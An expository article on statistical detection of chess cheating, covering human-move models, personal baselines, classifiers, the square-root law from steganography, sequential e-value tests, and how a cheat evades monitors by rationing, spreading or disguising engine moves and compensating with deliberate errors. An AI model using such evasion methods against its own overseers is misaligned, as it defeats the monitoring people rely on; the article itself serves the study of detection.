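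To fix this, he had Stockfish evaluate the 16 moves that Maia-3 rated most likely, and trained a small network to adjust their probabilities. Accuracy rose from 61.1% to 68.2% for players rated above 3000 but hardly changed below 2800. Stockfish's evaluations helped most where Maia-3's top move was a tactical mistake and the player had chosen Stockfish's top move instead.

If an engine is the best predictor of an honest elite player's moves, P and Q are closer together, and each move that matches the engine's is weaker evidence of cheating. For example, if the human probability of a move rises from 0.02 to 0.20 and the cheater's probability stays the same, the ratio between them falls from 30 to 3.

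The training data may also include cheats. McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg assumed that the Lichess archive was almost entirely genuine human play, which seems about right for ordinary players. But among players rated between 2900 and 3000, Carlson found that 59 to 77% of the raw data came from openly labelled engine accounts and accounts that Lichess had marked for breaking its rules. Above 3000 the share was at least 76%. A model trained on those games would learn to treat engine moves as strong human play. Carlson removed the marked accounts, which left only 105 players in his top test group, but nobody can remove the cheats that Lichess has not caught.

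### Comparing players with their own past

*How Much Can a Few Engine Moves Help?* suggests two baselines for suspicious play, general human behaviour and the player's own history. To use the second, P must model one person. McIlroy-Young, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning Models of Individual Behavior in Chess*, built such models for 400 Lichess players, each with at least 20,000 games, by continuing Maia's training on each player's games. The personal models predicted their players' moves 4 to 5 percentage points more accurately than the nearest general Maia. For players with about 5,000 games the gain was roughly 2 points, and with 1,000 games the personal model did worse than the general one.

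Tang and colleagues reduced the requirement to about 20 games. They first trained Maia-2 on a set of very active players, then modeled each newcomer by starting from the most similar of those players and adjusting. This raised accuracy from 51.5% to 53.2%.

An edge of a few percentage points in prediction accuracy is enough to identify a player. The 2020 experiment ran all 400 personal models on 100 games by an unnamed player and chose the model with the most correct predictions, which was the right one 98% of the time. Over 3,000 moves, an edge of 5 points gives 150 extra correct predictions, while the standard deviation of a single model's total due to chance is only about 27. Excluding the first five moves by each side lowered the success rate to 95%, and excluding the first fifteen lowered it to 55%. With only the players' serious mistakes, the success rate was 99%.

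In *Detecting Individual Decision-Making Style*, McIlroy-Young, Wang and colleagues (2022) adapted a method for recognising speakers by voice to identify chess players without training a model for each one. A network turns each game into a list of 512 numbers, and the average over a player's games serves as that player's signature. From 100 games without the openings, the method picked the right player out of 2,844 candidates 86% of the time. With the openings, it was 98% accurate, though a simple comparison of opening moves was 93% accurate. It identified only 31% of high-ranked players, a group the network had not been trained on.

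A personal baseline can protect an honest player whose style is unusual. If the general model gives a move a probability of 0.02 but this player's record supports 0.10, the ratio drops from 30 to 6. A personal baseline can also expose play that is normal for the player's rating but unusual for that player.

But honest players change too. In the 2022 study, the games a single player opened as White with the king's pawn looked as different from those they opened with the queen's pawn as the games of two different people. A player who takes up a new opening, or a teenager who improves quickly, could therefore be mistaken for someone else. If a player has cheated from the start, their baseline already includes the cheating. *Derived metrics for the game of Go* (2020) notes that a rating history can reveal a sudden run of wins, but that clever cheats who consult an AI only occasionally may be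 impossible to catch that way.

Personal models also add least for strong players. In Carlson's tests on players above 2500, personal information left accuracy at 62.8%. In the identification experiments, the model only had to pick the closest name from a list. Those experiments did not measure how often an honest player's new games differ greatly from their old ones, which is the error rate a monitor needs.

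### Classifiers trained on known cheats

Another approach is to train a network to tell apart games labelled honest or dishonest, without separate models P and Q. Lichess has two such tools, both with public code. *irwin* runs Stockfish on a player's games and passes the results to a neural network. *Kaladin* applies a type of network used for image recognition to "insights", the site's statistics about a player. According to a post in the forum thread *How Do Lichess Detect Cheater?*, Irwin detects play characteristic of engines, while Kaladin detects play uncharacteristic of the player. Lichess keeps the user data private, and Kaladin's public page gives no error rates.

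In *Detecting Fair Play Violations in Chess Using Neural Networks*, Iavich and Kevanishvili (2024) report a classifier that told human games from engine games with 98% accuracy on a collection of 25,000 games. Its inputs included centipawn loss according to several engines, the time spent on each move, and how far the play departed from Maia's predictions and from the player's own style. They left out games in which a human and an engine shared the moves, so the result is little evidence of how well the classifier would detect selective engine use.

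A classifier with 98% accuracy can still flag more honest players than cheats when cheating is rare. The paper does not report separate error rates for missed engines and wrongly flagged humans, but suppose both were 2%. Among 10,000 online players, 100 of them cheats, the classifier would flag 98 cheats and 198 honest players.

The labels are a deeper problem, because a playing site knows only about the cheats it has caught and a few who have confessed, and it counts everybody else as honest. If 60 of 100 cheats play like engines and get caught while 40 are careful and escape, a classifier that flags exactly those 60 will score 100% against the labels, although its true power is 60%. A better classifier that also flags 20 of the careful cheats will appear to have 20 false positives, and further training will push it to stop flagging them. If the site then uses the classifier's decisions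 as labels for the next version, past mistakes, including bans of honest players, can reinforce themselves.

In another forum thread, *Analysis of Lichess' cheating detection with Machine Learning (ML)*, a participant asked whether human arbiters could supply the labels, or whether Lichess could add games with artificial cheating. Arbiters would add information from outside the classifier, but they also miss careful cheats. Labels for artificial cheating are certainly correct because the experimenter knows which moves came from the engine. Such games can measure a detector's power against the strategies the experimenter thought of, but real cheats may use others.

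### A public model also helps the cheat

Anyone can download Maia-3, and a cheat can use it to see which engine moves would look strange from a player of a given rating. McIlroy-Young and colleagues acknowledged in their paper on models of individual players that such models could help people evade cheating detection. They added that copying a human model's moves is less effective than copying an engine's, because the model predicts what a person would play rather than the best move.

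Suppose an agent knows both P and Q and refuses any move with a likelihood ratio above 3. Each move can then at most triple the odds against it, and the monitor needs four moves with a ratio of 3 to get more evidence than one move with a ratio of 30 would provide. The agent plays worse as a result, since some of the moves it refuses would have won games.

Making the public model more accurate does not remove the difficulty. An agent that imitates a crude model also copies its errors, which a monitor with a better private model may notice. As the public model gets closer to real human play, there are fewer errors to notice. The monitor can still gain an advantage from information the public model lacks, which is one reason playing sites keep parts of their detectors secret.

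## What a few engine moves gain and how little they show

A player who copies the engine on every move will usually fail Regan's test within a few games, so a careful cheat copies only one or two moves per game. The monitor needs to know how much the cheat gains from those moves and how many games it takes to distinguish them from honest play.

### One or two moves at the right moment

In *On the Effect of Cheating in Chess* (2026), Daniel Keren, a computer scientist at the University of Haifa, measured how much a player gains from a few engine moves. Keren had the engine Stockfish play against itself, with both sides at a strength of 1500, about that of a solid club player. A helper, Stockfish at its maximum setting of 3190, could choose a limited number of White's moves. Keren then compared White's average score with and without this help.

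| Help for White | Average score | Gain in rating points |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.515 | – |
| 1 move at a random moment | 0.512 | none |
| 5 moves at random moments | 0.585 | about 50 |
| 1 well-timed move | 0.705 | about 140 |
| 2 well-timed moves | 0.822 | about 255 |

The last column comes from using the Elo formula in reverse, to convert a score into a rating lead. A score of 0.705 corresponds to a lead of 151 points. The unaided score of 0.515 corresponds to a lead of 10 points, which White has from moving first, so one well-timed move is worth about 140 points.

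Timing matters because most moves hardly affect the result. In a typical position, the weak engine's own move is nearly as good as the helper's, so help at a random moment is usually wasted. Occasionally, though, the player is about to make a move that loses much of their expected score, and a single better move can save the game. The helper finds such moments by comparing White's expected score after each of the two moves. It must also decide whether to step in now or wait for a bigger chance that may never come. With one move of help, a simple rule that ignores the value of waiting scored 0.656, and a method that accounts for it scored 0.705.

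Better timing seems to offer little further gain. Keren also tried a version with hindsight, which played out the game both ways, using the help now or at the next opportunity, and kept the better result. This raised the average score by only 0.018, and part of that gain comes from choosing the better of two uncertain results. When the simple rule allowed help on three moves, it used all three in only 44% of games, because White was often winning already.

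These results are for weak engines, and nobody has repeated the experiment with human players. The Maia experiments showed that weakening an engine does not make it play like a person. But Keren compared how well engines and people turn an advantage into a win, using Lichess games between players rated 1500 to 1520. From positions at move 30 where White's expected score was 0.75, the engines averaged 0.81 and the humans 0.64. Over ten comparisons, the average gap was about 0.08. Subtracting that gap from 0.705 gives roughly 0.63 for a human with one well-timed move, a gain of about 85 rating points.

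That correction is rough. The gap was largest for the biggest advantages, the kind a well-timed move produces, so 0.08 may be too small. But part of the gap may just be a difference in strength, because a Lichess rating of 1500 and an engine setting of 1500 are on different scales. We also can't tell from the experiment how much the help would be worth to a grandmaster, who makes fewer large errors for an engine to correct but is much better at winning from a good position. And Keren's helper watched every move, which in a tournament hall would take an accomplice or a device that is always on, whereas a player who slips out once with a phone has to guess which moment matters.

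Goldowsky quotes the former world champion Viswanathan Anand as saying that one bit per game, a yes or no on whether a sacrifice is sound, could be worth 150 rating points. Regan called this a reliable estimate and said that an isolated move was "almost uncatchable" with his regular methods. Anand's figure is close to Keren's 140 points, but this may be a coincidence, since Anand had much stronger players and a smaller hint in mind.

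A hint of this kind is also harder to detect than a whole move. If the player would have made the sacrifice half the time without help, the engine's approval raises the probability of the move from ½ to 1, so the likelihood ratio is only 2.

Other grandmasters doubt that the tests can catch such players. Fabiano Caruana said on a podcast that he is very skeptical of Regan's calculations because he knows of a cheater they missed, Time reported in 2022. Regan replied that it was fair to lament that his test was not more sensitive.

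### How many games a monitor would need

Suppose the monitor scores 40 positions per game, and an honest player matches the engine in half of them. Honest play then gives 20 matches a game on average, with a standard deviation of √(40 × ½ × ½) = 3.16. Now the player takes k moves from the engine. All k of them match, but the player would have found half of them anyway, so the expected surplus is k/2 matches. Dividing by the standard deviation, as in Regan's z-score, gives the expected shift in one game:

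$$\frac{k/2}{\sqrt{40/4}} = \frac{k}{\sqrt{40}}.$$

Over g games, the surplus grows in proportion to g, but the standard deviation grows only in proportion to √g. The expected z-score is therefore

$$E[z] = k\sqrt{\frac{g}{40}}.$$

An honest player would reach a z of 5 about once in 3.5 million tries. E[z] reaches 5 after g = 1000/k² games.

| Assisted moves per game | Games until the expected z is 5 |
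|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 |
| 2 | 250 |
| 3 | 111 |
| 5 | 40 |
| 10 | 10 |

A professional who plays 50 games a year and uses two engine moves in each would need five years to reach an expected z-score of 5. Even then, only about half of such players would have a z-score above 5, because luck moves each player's score up or down by about 1.

The calculation assumes a match rate of one half. For a different rate p, the number of games is multiplied by p/(1 − p). With two assisted moves a game, the number would be about 160 for a player rated 1400, who matches 39% of the time, and about 390 for one rated 2800, who matches 61%. The calculation also assumes that the monitor's engine chooses the same moves as the cheat's and that successive moves are independent. If correcting for dependence raises the standard deviation by 10%, 250 games become about 300.

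A more important assumption is that the player would have found half of the assisted moves alone. Keren's helper intervenes when the player is about to choose a worse move. If every assisted move replaces one that would not have matched, the surplus is k matches per game instead of k/2, and the number of games needed falls to a quarter. Two well-timed moves per game would then take about 63 games to reach an expected z of 5, which is still more than a year of professional chess.

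The formula also assumes that the player's rating stays the same, but the assisted moves win games and raise it. If two well-timed moves per game add 255 points, an honest player with the new rating would match the engine about 1.6 more times in 40 moves than one with the old rating. The two assisted moves add between one and two matches. Once the rating has caught up, the cheat's match rate is close to normal for that rating, and further games add little evidence. The monitor can still ask why the rating rose, but many teenagers improve that much honestly.

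Regan has been more optimistic. He told Time that, by his rule of thumb, nine games are enough to expose a player who takes three engine moves in each. The formula gives that player an expected z of only 1.4, or 2.8 if every assisted move replaced a miss. Regan's test of the average scaled difference may do better than a count of matches, because avoiding a large error changes the average more than avoiding a small one. Tournament officials may also accept a lower z-score if they have other evidence, such as a hidden device. But if the moves are the only evidence, nine games look like far too few. Regan conceded that a player who cheats only once or twice per game could gain an advantage without being noticed.

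### The square-root law

Let n be the number of scored moves in the whole record and m the number that came from the engine. With k moves in each of g games, m = kg and n = 40g, and the expected z-score becomes simply m/√n. It stays constant if m grows in proportion to the square root of n. A player who wants to keep it at 2.5 can take this many moves:

| Games | Scored moves | Assisted moves | Assisted moves per game |
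|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 1,000 | 79 | 3.2 |
| 100 | 4,000 | 158 | 1.6 |
| 400 | 16,000 | 316 | 0.8 |

If the monitor flags only scores above 5, it will catch about one in 160 of these players, however long the record is. Regan told Time that he would discover any pattern of cheating in the long run, no matter how occasional. That is true of a player who keeps taking the same number of engine moves per game, because the expected z then grows with √g, but not of one who gradually takes fewer.

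A cleverer test than counting matches would not change this if it used the same kind of information. The proof comes from steganography, the practice of hiding a message in an innocent-looking file, for example by changing pixels in a photograph. *An Information-Theoretic Model for Steganography* (Cachin, 2000) treats detection as a choice between two hypotheses, an innocent file and an altered one, and measures security by the relative entropy (Kullback–Leibler divergence) between their distributions. If the relative entropy is D bits, a detector that never flags an innocent file must miss at least a fraction 2^(−D) of the altered ones. At D = 0, the two kinds of file have identical distributions and no detector can tell them apart.

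In the chess example, raising the match rate from ½ to ½ + ε adds about 2.9ε² bits of evidence per move. If m assisted moves are scattered at random among n, then ε = m/(2n), and the evidence in the whole record comes to

$$n \times 2.9\left(\frac{m}{2n}\right)^2 \approx 0.72\,\frac{m^2}{n} \text{ bits.}$$

With m = 2.5√n, this is 4.5 bits for any n, enough to multiply the odds that the player cheated by about 23. Over the board, where perhaps 1 player in 10,000 cheats, that would raise the probability to only 0.2%.

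A theorem in Andrew Ker's *Capacity of (Imperfect) Stegosystems* (2010) fits the match count almost exactly. A file consists of n independent bits, each with probability p of being 1. A hidden message affects m of them, chosen at random, and each affected bit instead has probability q of being 1. If m grows faster than √n, the accuracy of a detector that counts the ones approaches 100%. If m grows more slowly than √n, every detector becomes nearly useless. If m stays in a fixed proportion to √n, as in the table above, the accuracy of the best detector settles at a fixed level.

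In chess, a 1 is a move that matches the engine's choice, p is the honest match rate and q is close to 1. Real moves are not independent, but Ker, Filler and Fridrich extended the theorem to files in which each pixel depends on the one before, and Ker conjectured that it holds whenever the dependence fades quickly enough with distance. Ker and other colleagues also found the square-root pattern when they tested detectors on real images.

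A similar law applies to radio. In *Limits of Reliable Communication with Low Probability of Detection on AWGN Channels*, Bash, Goeckel and Towsley (2012) imagined Alice sending a faint signal to Bob while a warden, Willie, tries to tell it apart from background noise. They added Willie's probability of a false alarm to his probability of missing a transmission, a total that equals 1 if he guesses without listening. Alice can keep this total as close to 1 as she likes while sending a number of bits proportional to √n in n uses of the channel. If the number of bits grows any faster, as n increases either Willie is certain to detect her or Bob can't read the message reliably.

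The reason is the same as in chess. The evidence in each use of the channel grows with the square of the signal's power, so Alice can keep the total evidence over n uses constant by lowering the power in proportion to 1/√n. The theorem assumes that the noise is Gaussian (it follows a bell curve), has nonzero power, and is independent from one use to the next. Alice and Bob must share a secret codebook, and Alice must know a minimum for the noise on Willie's channel. If she doesn't know one, the number of bits has to grow more slowly than √n.

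This standard of secrecy is much stricter than a chess cheat needs. To keep the monitor's total error above 0.95, the cheat would be limited to about eight assisted moves in 4,000, compared with 158 at an expected z of 2.5. The cheat can risk the larger number because a monitor who wants to avoid punishing honest players cannot act on a z of 2.5.

A cheat must also decide how to divide the help among games. Ker's *Batch Steganography and Pooled Steganalysis* studies a sender with many files in which to hide a message. If the detector pools its evidence across files, the amount the sender can safely hide grows only with the square root of the number of files. In many situations the sender should leave some files untouched. Neither side has a single best strategy, because the best way to spread the message and the best way to combine the evidence depend on each other. In chess, a monitor who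 looks only at each player's most suspicious game gives the cheat a reason to spread the help thinly, while one who counts mildly suspicious games gives the cheat a reason to save it for a few important games.

### When the monitor knows less, or more

All these results assume that the monitor knows exactly how honest outputs behave. If it doesn't, the agent can exceed the square-root limit. *Covert Communication with Finite Blocklength in AWGN Channels* (2017) cites several proofs that Alice can send at a constant rate if Willie is unsure how noisy his channel is. Uncertainty about a chess player's true strength has the same effect. If the monitor knows a player's strength only to within 50 rating points, the expected match rate is uncertain by 0.8 percentage points. Taking two moves from the engine every three games raises the match rate by about that much. A cheat could do this indefinitely,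 and an inaccurate rating would remain a possible explanation.

A monitor needs much less evidence if it knows where to look. The codebook that Alice and Bob share is the only thing hidden from Willie, and Ker proved that the secret needed to locate a hidden message must grow at least in proportion to the message. A chess cheat has no receiver to share a secret with, but still depends on the monitor not knowing which moves came from the engine. Regan told Goldowsky that even a few moves can be statistically significant if each was a choice between, say, four equally good options. An honest player would match the engine on such a move one time in four. If the monitor could pick out the two assisted moves in each game, it would have ten matches in a row after five games, whereas the match count would have needed 250 games. An honest player would produce those ten matches with a probability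 of about one in a million.

A test of selected moves is fair only if the monitor chooses them for some reason other than that they match the engine's. For example, an arbiter might note when a player left the board. Regan compared the procedure to a police line-up. The arbiter would tell him how many moves were suspect, and he would try to identify them. He had not yet tested these ideas when he described them in 2014.

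### A few moves that each stand out

The square-root law also depends on how much evidence a single move can provide. If honest players choose the engine's move half the time in a position, a match there can at most double the odds of cheating. An engine move that honest players almost never find is much stronger evidence, but a simple count of matches gives both the same weight.

Donoho and Jin (2004), in *Higher Criticism for Detecting Sparse Heterogeneous Mixtures*, examined how rare and how weak an effect can be before it becomes undetectable. They assumed n independent observations, which normally all come from a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. If something is going on, a small number of them, n^(1−β), come from a curve with a higher mean,

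$$\mu = \sqrt{2r\ln n}.$$

They took β between ½ and 1, so the number of affected observations is below √n and has almost no influence on the total. Whether any test can detect them depends on whether r exceeds a boundary, which the mathematician Yuri Ingster had found earlier:

$$\rho^*(\beta) = \begin{cases} \beta - \tfrac12 & \text{if } \tfrac12 < \beta \le \tfrac34,\\ \left(1-\sqrt{1-\beta}\right)^2 & \text{if } \tfrac34 < \beta < 1. \end{cases}$$

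Above the boundary, the errors of the best test shrink to zero as n grows. Below it, no test does better than guessing.

Take 20 assisted moves among 4,000. Then β is 0.64, the boundary is at r = 0.14, and each assisted move must stand out by about 1.5 standard deviations to be detectable. With only five assisted moves, it would take about 2.3. A match in a 50–50 position is exactly one standard deviation above the average, so match counts fall short in both cases. (The theory describes what happens as n grows without limit, and matches do not follow a bell curve, so these numbers are only a guide.)

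The best test for this problem normally requires knowing β and r in advance, but a monitor does not know them. Donoho and Jin showed that the *higher criticism* statistic succeeds everywhere above the boundary without that knowledge. The idea comes from the statistician John Tukey, who told of a young psychologist proud that 11 of 250 tests were significant at the 5% level, when chance alone would produce 12.5 on average. Tukey proposed comparing the number of significant results with the number expected by chance. Higher criticism does this at many significance levels and takes the largest excess, measured in standard deviations.

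Suppose honest players at a given rating make a certain kind of surprising but strong move once in 100 turns. In 4,000 turns they would make 40 on average, with a standard deviation of 6.3. If a cheat adds 20 assisted moves of this kind, the total of about 60 is 3.2 standard deviations above that average. The same 20 moves would shift the overall match count by less than one standard deviation.

This approach works only if the null model is right about rare moves. If honest players really make such moves 1.5 times in 100 turns, 60 is the expected number. Learned models of human play are better suited to this than Regan's formula, but they can also be wrong about small probabilities. The cheat can respond by skipping any engine move that looks too strange.

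### Playing worse elsewhere to hide the help

So far the help has always shifted the record in one direction, but a player can also cancel the shift by deliberately playing weaker moves at other times. This removes a condition that the square-root law depends on. *Fundamental Limits of Communication with Low Probability of Detection* (Wang, Wornell and Zheng, 2015) proves the law for channels with a limited set of signals, provided that the distribution of what the warden observes during silence is not a mixture of the distributions the signals produce. If it is, Alice can send those signals in the right proportions to give the warden's observations the same distribution as silence, and no amount of data would expose her.

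A chess player who compensates tries to build such a mixture from assisted moves and deliberately inferior ones. Suppose that two assisted moves per game each replace a move that would not have matched the engine's first choice. The player then has two extra matches, and can remove them by rejecting the engine's first choice on two other turns when they would have played it. The expected number of matches returns to 20, and z stays near zero over any number of games. If the player chooses turns on which the second-best move is only 0.05 pawns worse, they lose a tenth of a pawn per game by compensating, while the help may have saved a whole piece.

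The player must give up more to hide the help from the average scaled difference. If the two assisted moves prevented errors worth two pawns in total, giving back a tenth of a pawn leaves the average error suspiciously low. To return that test to normal as well, the player must give back about as much as the help saved. If the monitor measured errors by exactly how much they reduce the player's expected score, giving back the full amount would cancel the entire gain.

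Compensation therefore helps the player only where the monitor's measure differs from what the player cares about. Giving up a pawn may make no difference in a dead-drawn ending but lose the game in a sharp position. Regan's model reduces this difference by leaving out lopsided positions, where a deliberate mistake would do the player the least harm, and by giving less weight to errors when one side is ahead. Some difference remains because two positions with the same engine value can be very different to play.

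How much an engine's help shows also depends on the player's strength. A writer for ChessBase suggests that he might lose an average of 0.15 pawns per move, and a top grandmaster only 0.02. Over 40 moves, the writer would lose six pawns and the grandmaster 0.8. If an engine saved each of them half a pawn, the writer's total would fall by only 8%, which is easy to miss among his ordinary mistakes, while the grandmaster's would fall by more than 60%. To keep a normal average, the grandmaster would have to lose half a pawn on other moves, against opponents who are good at exploiting such errors.

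A cheat can also disguise the assisted moves. *The Problem of Catching Chess Cheaters* (2014), a post on the blog that Regan writes with the computer scientist Richard Lipton, mentions "Top-3 Cheating", in which the player chooses at random among the engine's three best moves. Someone who did this on every turn would match the engine's first choice only a third of the time. The z-score for matches would be about −2 after one game, which looks like unusually weak play. But in positions with only one good move, the player would choose a bad one two times out of three. In another version from the post, the player chooses only among moves above a certain value, which avoids those mistakes.

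The post concludes that Regan cannot assume any particular strategy, and that detection is a kind of two-player game. A cheat who knew all the monitor's tests could try to pass them while giving up as little of the engine's advantage as possible. Each additional test rules out some of the ways to do this with little loss, and a secret test leaves the cheat unsure how much advantage to give up. The cheat also needs to know which mistakes are harmless, and may have to consult the engine again to find out.

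Even after successful compensation, the player still wins more often than expected from the quality of their moves. A monitor could check for this by comparing the player's results with their Intrinsic Performance Rating, the Elo rating that Regan calculates from moves alone. But that rating had a margin of ±155 points for Karpov's 18 games at Montreal, so a gain of 140 points would not show up in a single tournament.

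## Tests that use the order of moves and accumulate evidence

A cheat can bring the totals in Regan's tests back to normal by playing worse on some turns. Christian Turk and Nicholas Polson of the University of Chicago argue in *Chess Signatures of Play* that a monitor can still detect such a player by looking at when the good moves came in the game. They also propose a way to add up evidence after every game while limiting how many honest players the monitor ever flags.

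### Totals leave out where the good moves were

Suppose a player has two turns in easy positions and two in hard ones, and Regan's model gives an honest player a 90% chance of matching the engine on each easy turn and a 30% chance on each hard one.

| Turn | Position | Honest chance of a match | Player A | Player B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | easy | 90% | match | loses 30 centipawns |
| 2 | hard | 30% | loses 30 centipawns | match |
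| 3 | hard | 30% | loses 50 centipawns | match |
| 4 | easy | 90% | match | loses 50 centipawns |

Both players match the engine twice and lose an average of 20 centipawns. The model predicts 2.4 matches for each of them, with a standard deviation of 0.77, so both have z = −0.5. But an honest player would produce A's pattern of matches about 40% of the time (0.9 × 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.9) and B's only about once in 1,100 tries (0.1 × 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.1).

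Turk and Polson prove that, for games of any length, the match rate, the average centipawn loss and Regan's z-score all stay the same if the positions stay fixed and the good and bad moves change places among them. The z-score stays the same because it compares the actual number of matches, which the rearrangement doesn't change, with the expected number, which depends only on the positions.

A cheat can't make this kind of swap in every position of a real game. If the easy move is a recapture, the alternatives probably lose a whole piece, so the cheat can't avoid matching the engine there by giving up only 30 centipawns. The cheat needs positions where most people find the best move but another move is only slightly worse.

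### A signed area

Turk and Polson's remedy comes from the mathematics of paths. Plot each turn of a game as a point, with the difficulty of the position on the horizontal axis and the quality of the move on the vertical axis, and join the points in order. If quality tends to rise one turn after difficulty does, the line tends to circle in one direction. The area inside the loops counts as positive for that direction and negative for the other:

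$$A = \frac12\sum_t \left(c_{t-1}\,q_t - c_t\,q_{t-1}\right).$$

Here c_t is the difficulty on turn t, measured by the spread of the engine's values for the top moves, and q_t is the quality of the move, measured as negative centipawn loss. Except on the first and last turns, the formula multiplies the quality of each move by ½(c_{t−1} − c_{t+1}), which is half the drop in difficulty from the previous turn to the next.

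Suppose every position has difficulty 0 except the one on turn 5, which has difficulty 1. The move on turn 6 then has a weight of +½ and the move on turn 4 has −½. The move on turn 5 has a weight of zero, so how well the player handles the hard position does not affect the area.

This is a serious weakness, because someone who consults an engine in a hard position will normally play its move on that same turn. If quality rises on the same turn as difficulty, so that q_t = βc_t, each term of the sum is ½(βc_{t−1}c_t − βc_tc_{t−1}) = 0. An honest player whose moves get worse as positions get harder, with q_t = −αc_t, also has an area of zero. The area separates the two players only if the improvement comes after the rise in difficulty. That could happen if an accomplice's signal takes time to arrive, but it seems an odd assumption about cheats in general.

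The full test combines this area with five others. It follows four quantities through the game (time elapsed, difficulty, quality, and the running number of engine matches) and calculates an area for each of the six pairs. The area for difficulty and matches does respond directly to matches in hard positions. The test then measures how far a game's six areas lie from their averages in the player's honest games, allowing for their usual spread. The p-value is the share of honest games that are at least as unusual. Because this distance ignores direction, a game can get a small p-value for being unusual in a way that has nothing to do with engine help.

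### The trouble with checking after every game

One game contains little evidence, so an organiser will want to update the test as new games come in. Repeating an ordinary test in this way produces more false positives than the chosen limit allows. *Size of cancer clinical trials and stopping rules* (Pocock, 1978) describes the same problem in trials that compare two treatments. If the treatments are equally good, a single test at the 5% level gives a false positive 5% of the time. The chance of at least one false positive rises to 19% with ten tests on the accumulating data, 37% with 100 and 53% with 1,000, and a false positive is certain if testing never ends. This happens because the running result fluctuates by chance, and each test is another opportunity for it to cross the threshold.

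Pocock's solution was to use a stricter significance level for each check, about 1% to keep the overall false positive rate at 5% over ten checks. But the researcher has to decide the maximum number of checks in advance, and nobody knows how many games a chess player will play.

Testing each tournament separately leads to a similar problem. In *Littlewood's Law*, Regan considers a professional who has played 150 tournaments over 25 years. If that player is honest, there is still a 78% chance of at least one result that would occur by luck only once in 100 tournaments. Regan also mentions a grandmaster who plays far more often, about 25 events a year, and compares testing every one of them to giving the same athlete 25 drug tests.

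### E-values

An e-value is a nonnegative measure of evidence whose average is at most 1 if the agent is honest. Ramdas and Wang (2024), in *Hypothesis Testing with E-values*, explain it as a bet. A sceptic pays one dollar for a contract that returns E dollars, where E depends on what the agent does. If the agent is honest, the sceptic gets back at most a dollar on average, so a large payout is evidence of dishonesty.

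The likelihood ratio Q/P is the simplest example. Its average under honest behaviour is

$$\sum_x P(x)\,\frac{Q(x)}{P(x)} = \sum_x Q(x) = 1.$$

A sceptic bets that a coin lands heads 60% of the time rather than 50%. Each dollar staked pays back 0.6/0.5 = 1.2 dollars for heads and 0.4/0.5 = 0.8 dollars for tails. These payouts are e-values, and they multiply if the sceptic stakes the whole payout on the next flip each time. Heads, heads, tails turns one dollar into 1.2 × 1.2 × 0.8 ≈ 1.15 dollars.

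The product is still an e-value if each bet is fair given everything that has happened so far. *Anytime-Valid Confirmation of Label-Shift Corrections* (2026) points out that a ratio of two probabilities meets this condition when both take the current situation into account. The likelihood ratio of a chess move is such a ratio.

A monitor can average the e-values from two engines' analyses of the same games, and the result is also an e-value, however closely the analyses are related. Multiplying the e-values would count the same evidence twice. If one engine gives 200 and the other gives 4, the average is 102. Averaging is one way to handle engines that disagree, as Stockfish and Komodo did in the FIDE case.

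This work is worthwhile because of an inequality that the French mathematician Jean Ville published in 1939. *Game-theoretic statistics and safe anytime-valid inference* (2022) also credits Ville with the underlying idea of using a running fortune from fair bets as a test. Suppose a monitor starts every player's fortune at 1, multiplies it by a new e-value after each game, and flags and stops betting on anyone whose fortune reaches 100. Because the bets are fair, the average fortune over all honest players is never more than 1. If a share s of honest players ever reach 100, they contribute at least 100s to that average. So 100s can't be more than 1, which means that at most 1% of honest players are ever flagged.

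The 1% limit covers the player's whole career, even if the monitor checks after every game and can stop at any time. For a limit of 5%, the threshold would be 20.

The drawback is that the same data count as weaker evidence. A fair coin reaches 65 heads in 100 flips about once in 750 runs, but the e-value for that result is 1.2⁶⁵ × 0.8³⁵, or about 57, which is below the threshold of 100. If the coin lands heads 60% of the time, the evidence grows by 0.029 bits per flip on average, and the e-value takes about 230 flips to reach 100.

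But a monitor that can stop early often saves time. Ramdas and Wang compare two ways of telling the 60% coin from a fair one with error rates of 5% in both directions. A fixed-length test needs 280 flips. A sequential test that stops when the likelihood ratio reaches 20 or falls to 1/20 needs about 139 on average.

In practice, the false-positive rate is usually well below Ville's limit. *Claims, Designs, and Guarantees* (2026) simulated 100 checks on accumulating data from a study with no real effect. An ordinary 5% test gave a false positive in 37.6% of runs, while three e-value tests with a 5% limit did so in about 2%. *The Exact Ville Identity with Applications to E-Values* (de la Peña, Klass and colleagues, 2026) identifies three sources of the gap between the actual rate and Ville's limit. The fortune may jump past the threshold instead of landing on it, some bets may return less than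 a dollar on average for each dollar staked, and some bettors may still have money left when the monitoring ends. In the paper's example, a dollar becomes four dollars with a probability of 10%, stays at one dollar with a probability of 30%, and otherwise disappears. Ville's inequality allows a one-in-three chance of reaching three dollars, but the actual chance is 10%.

They also show how to use some of this slack. A monitor that commits to a fixed number of games can calculate a threshold below 100 that catches more cheats and still keeps false positives at 1%. If it continues past that number of games, it may lose the 1% guarantee.

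### One match, game by game

Turk and Polson turn each game's p-value into an e-value with the formula

$$f(p) = \frac{1 - p + p\ln p}{p\,(\ln p)^2}.$$

A p-value of 0.5 gives 0.64 and a p-value of 0.01 gives 4.45, so ordinary games slightly reduce the evidence and surprising ones increase it. They report that f averages 0.964 over honest games. With exact p-values the average is 1, which is still low enough for Ville's inequality to apply. The next table shows one of their simulated matches, in which the player gets heavy help.

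| Game | p-value | E-value | Running product |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.026 | 2.53 | 2.53 |
| 2 | 0.225 | 0.88 | 2.22 |
| 3 | 0.122 | 1.15 | 2.55 |
| 4 | 0.001 | 17.75 | 45.25 |
| 5 | 0.499 | 0.64 | 28.92 |
| 6 | 0.147 | 1.06 | 30.53 |
| 7 | 0.720 | 0.56 | 17.08 |
| 8 | 0.393 | 0.70 | 11.95 |
| 9 | 0.270 | 0.81 | 9.73 |
| 10 | 0.001 | 17.75 | 172.64 |
| 11 | 0.011 | 4.15 | 715.58 |
| 12 | 0.491 | 0.64 | 460.27 |

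The product passes 100 at game 10. Games 4 and 10 together multiply it by 315, while the other eight games up to that point cut it almost in half.

The two large e-values are both 17.75 because that is the most a single game can contribute, however strange it is, when compared with 800 honest reference games. It corresponds to a p-value of 1 in 801, the smallest that such a comparison can give. The monitor therefore needs at least two games to reach 100. With only 100 reference games, a single game could contribute at most about 4.5, and the monitor would need at least four. A professional who plays 50 games a year would take 16 years to produce 800 reference games, and their style would change in that time.

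### What the simulations found

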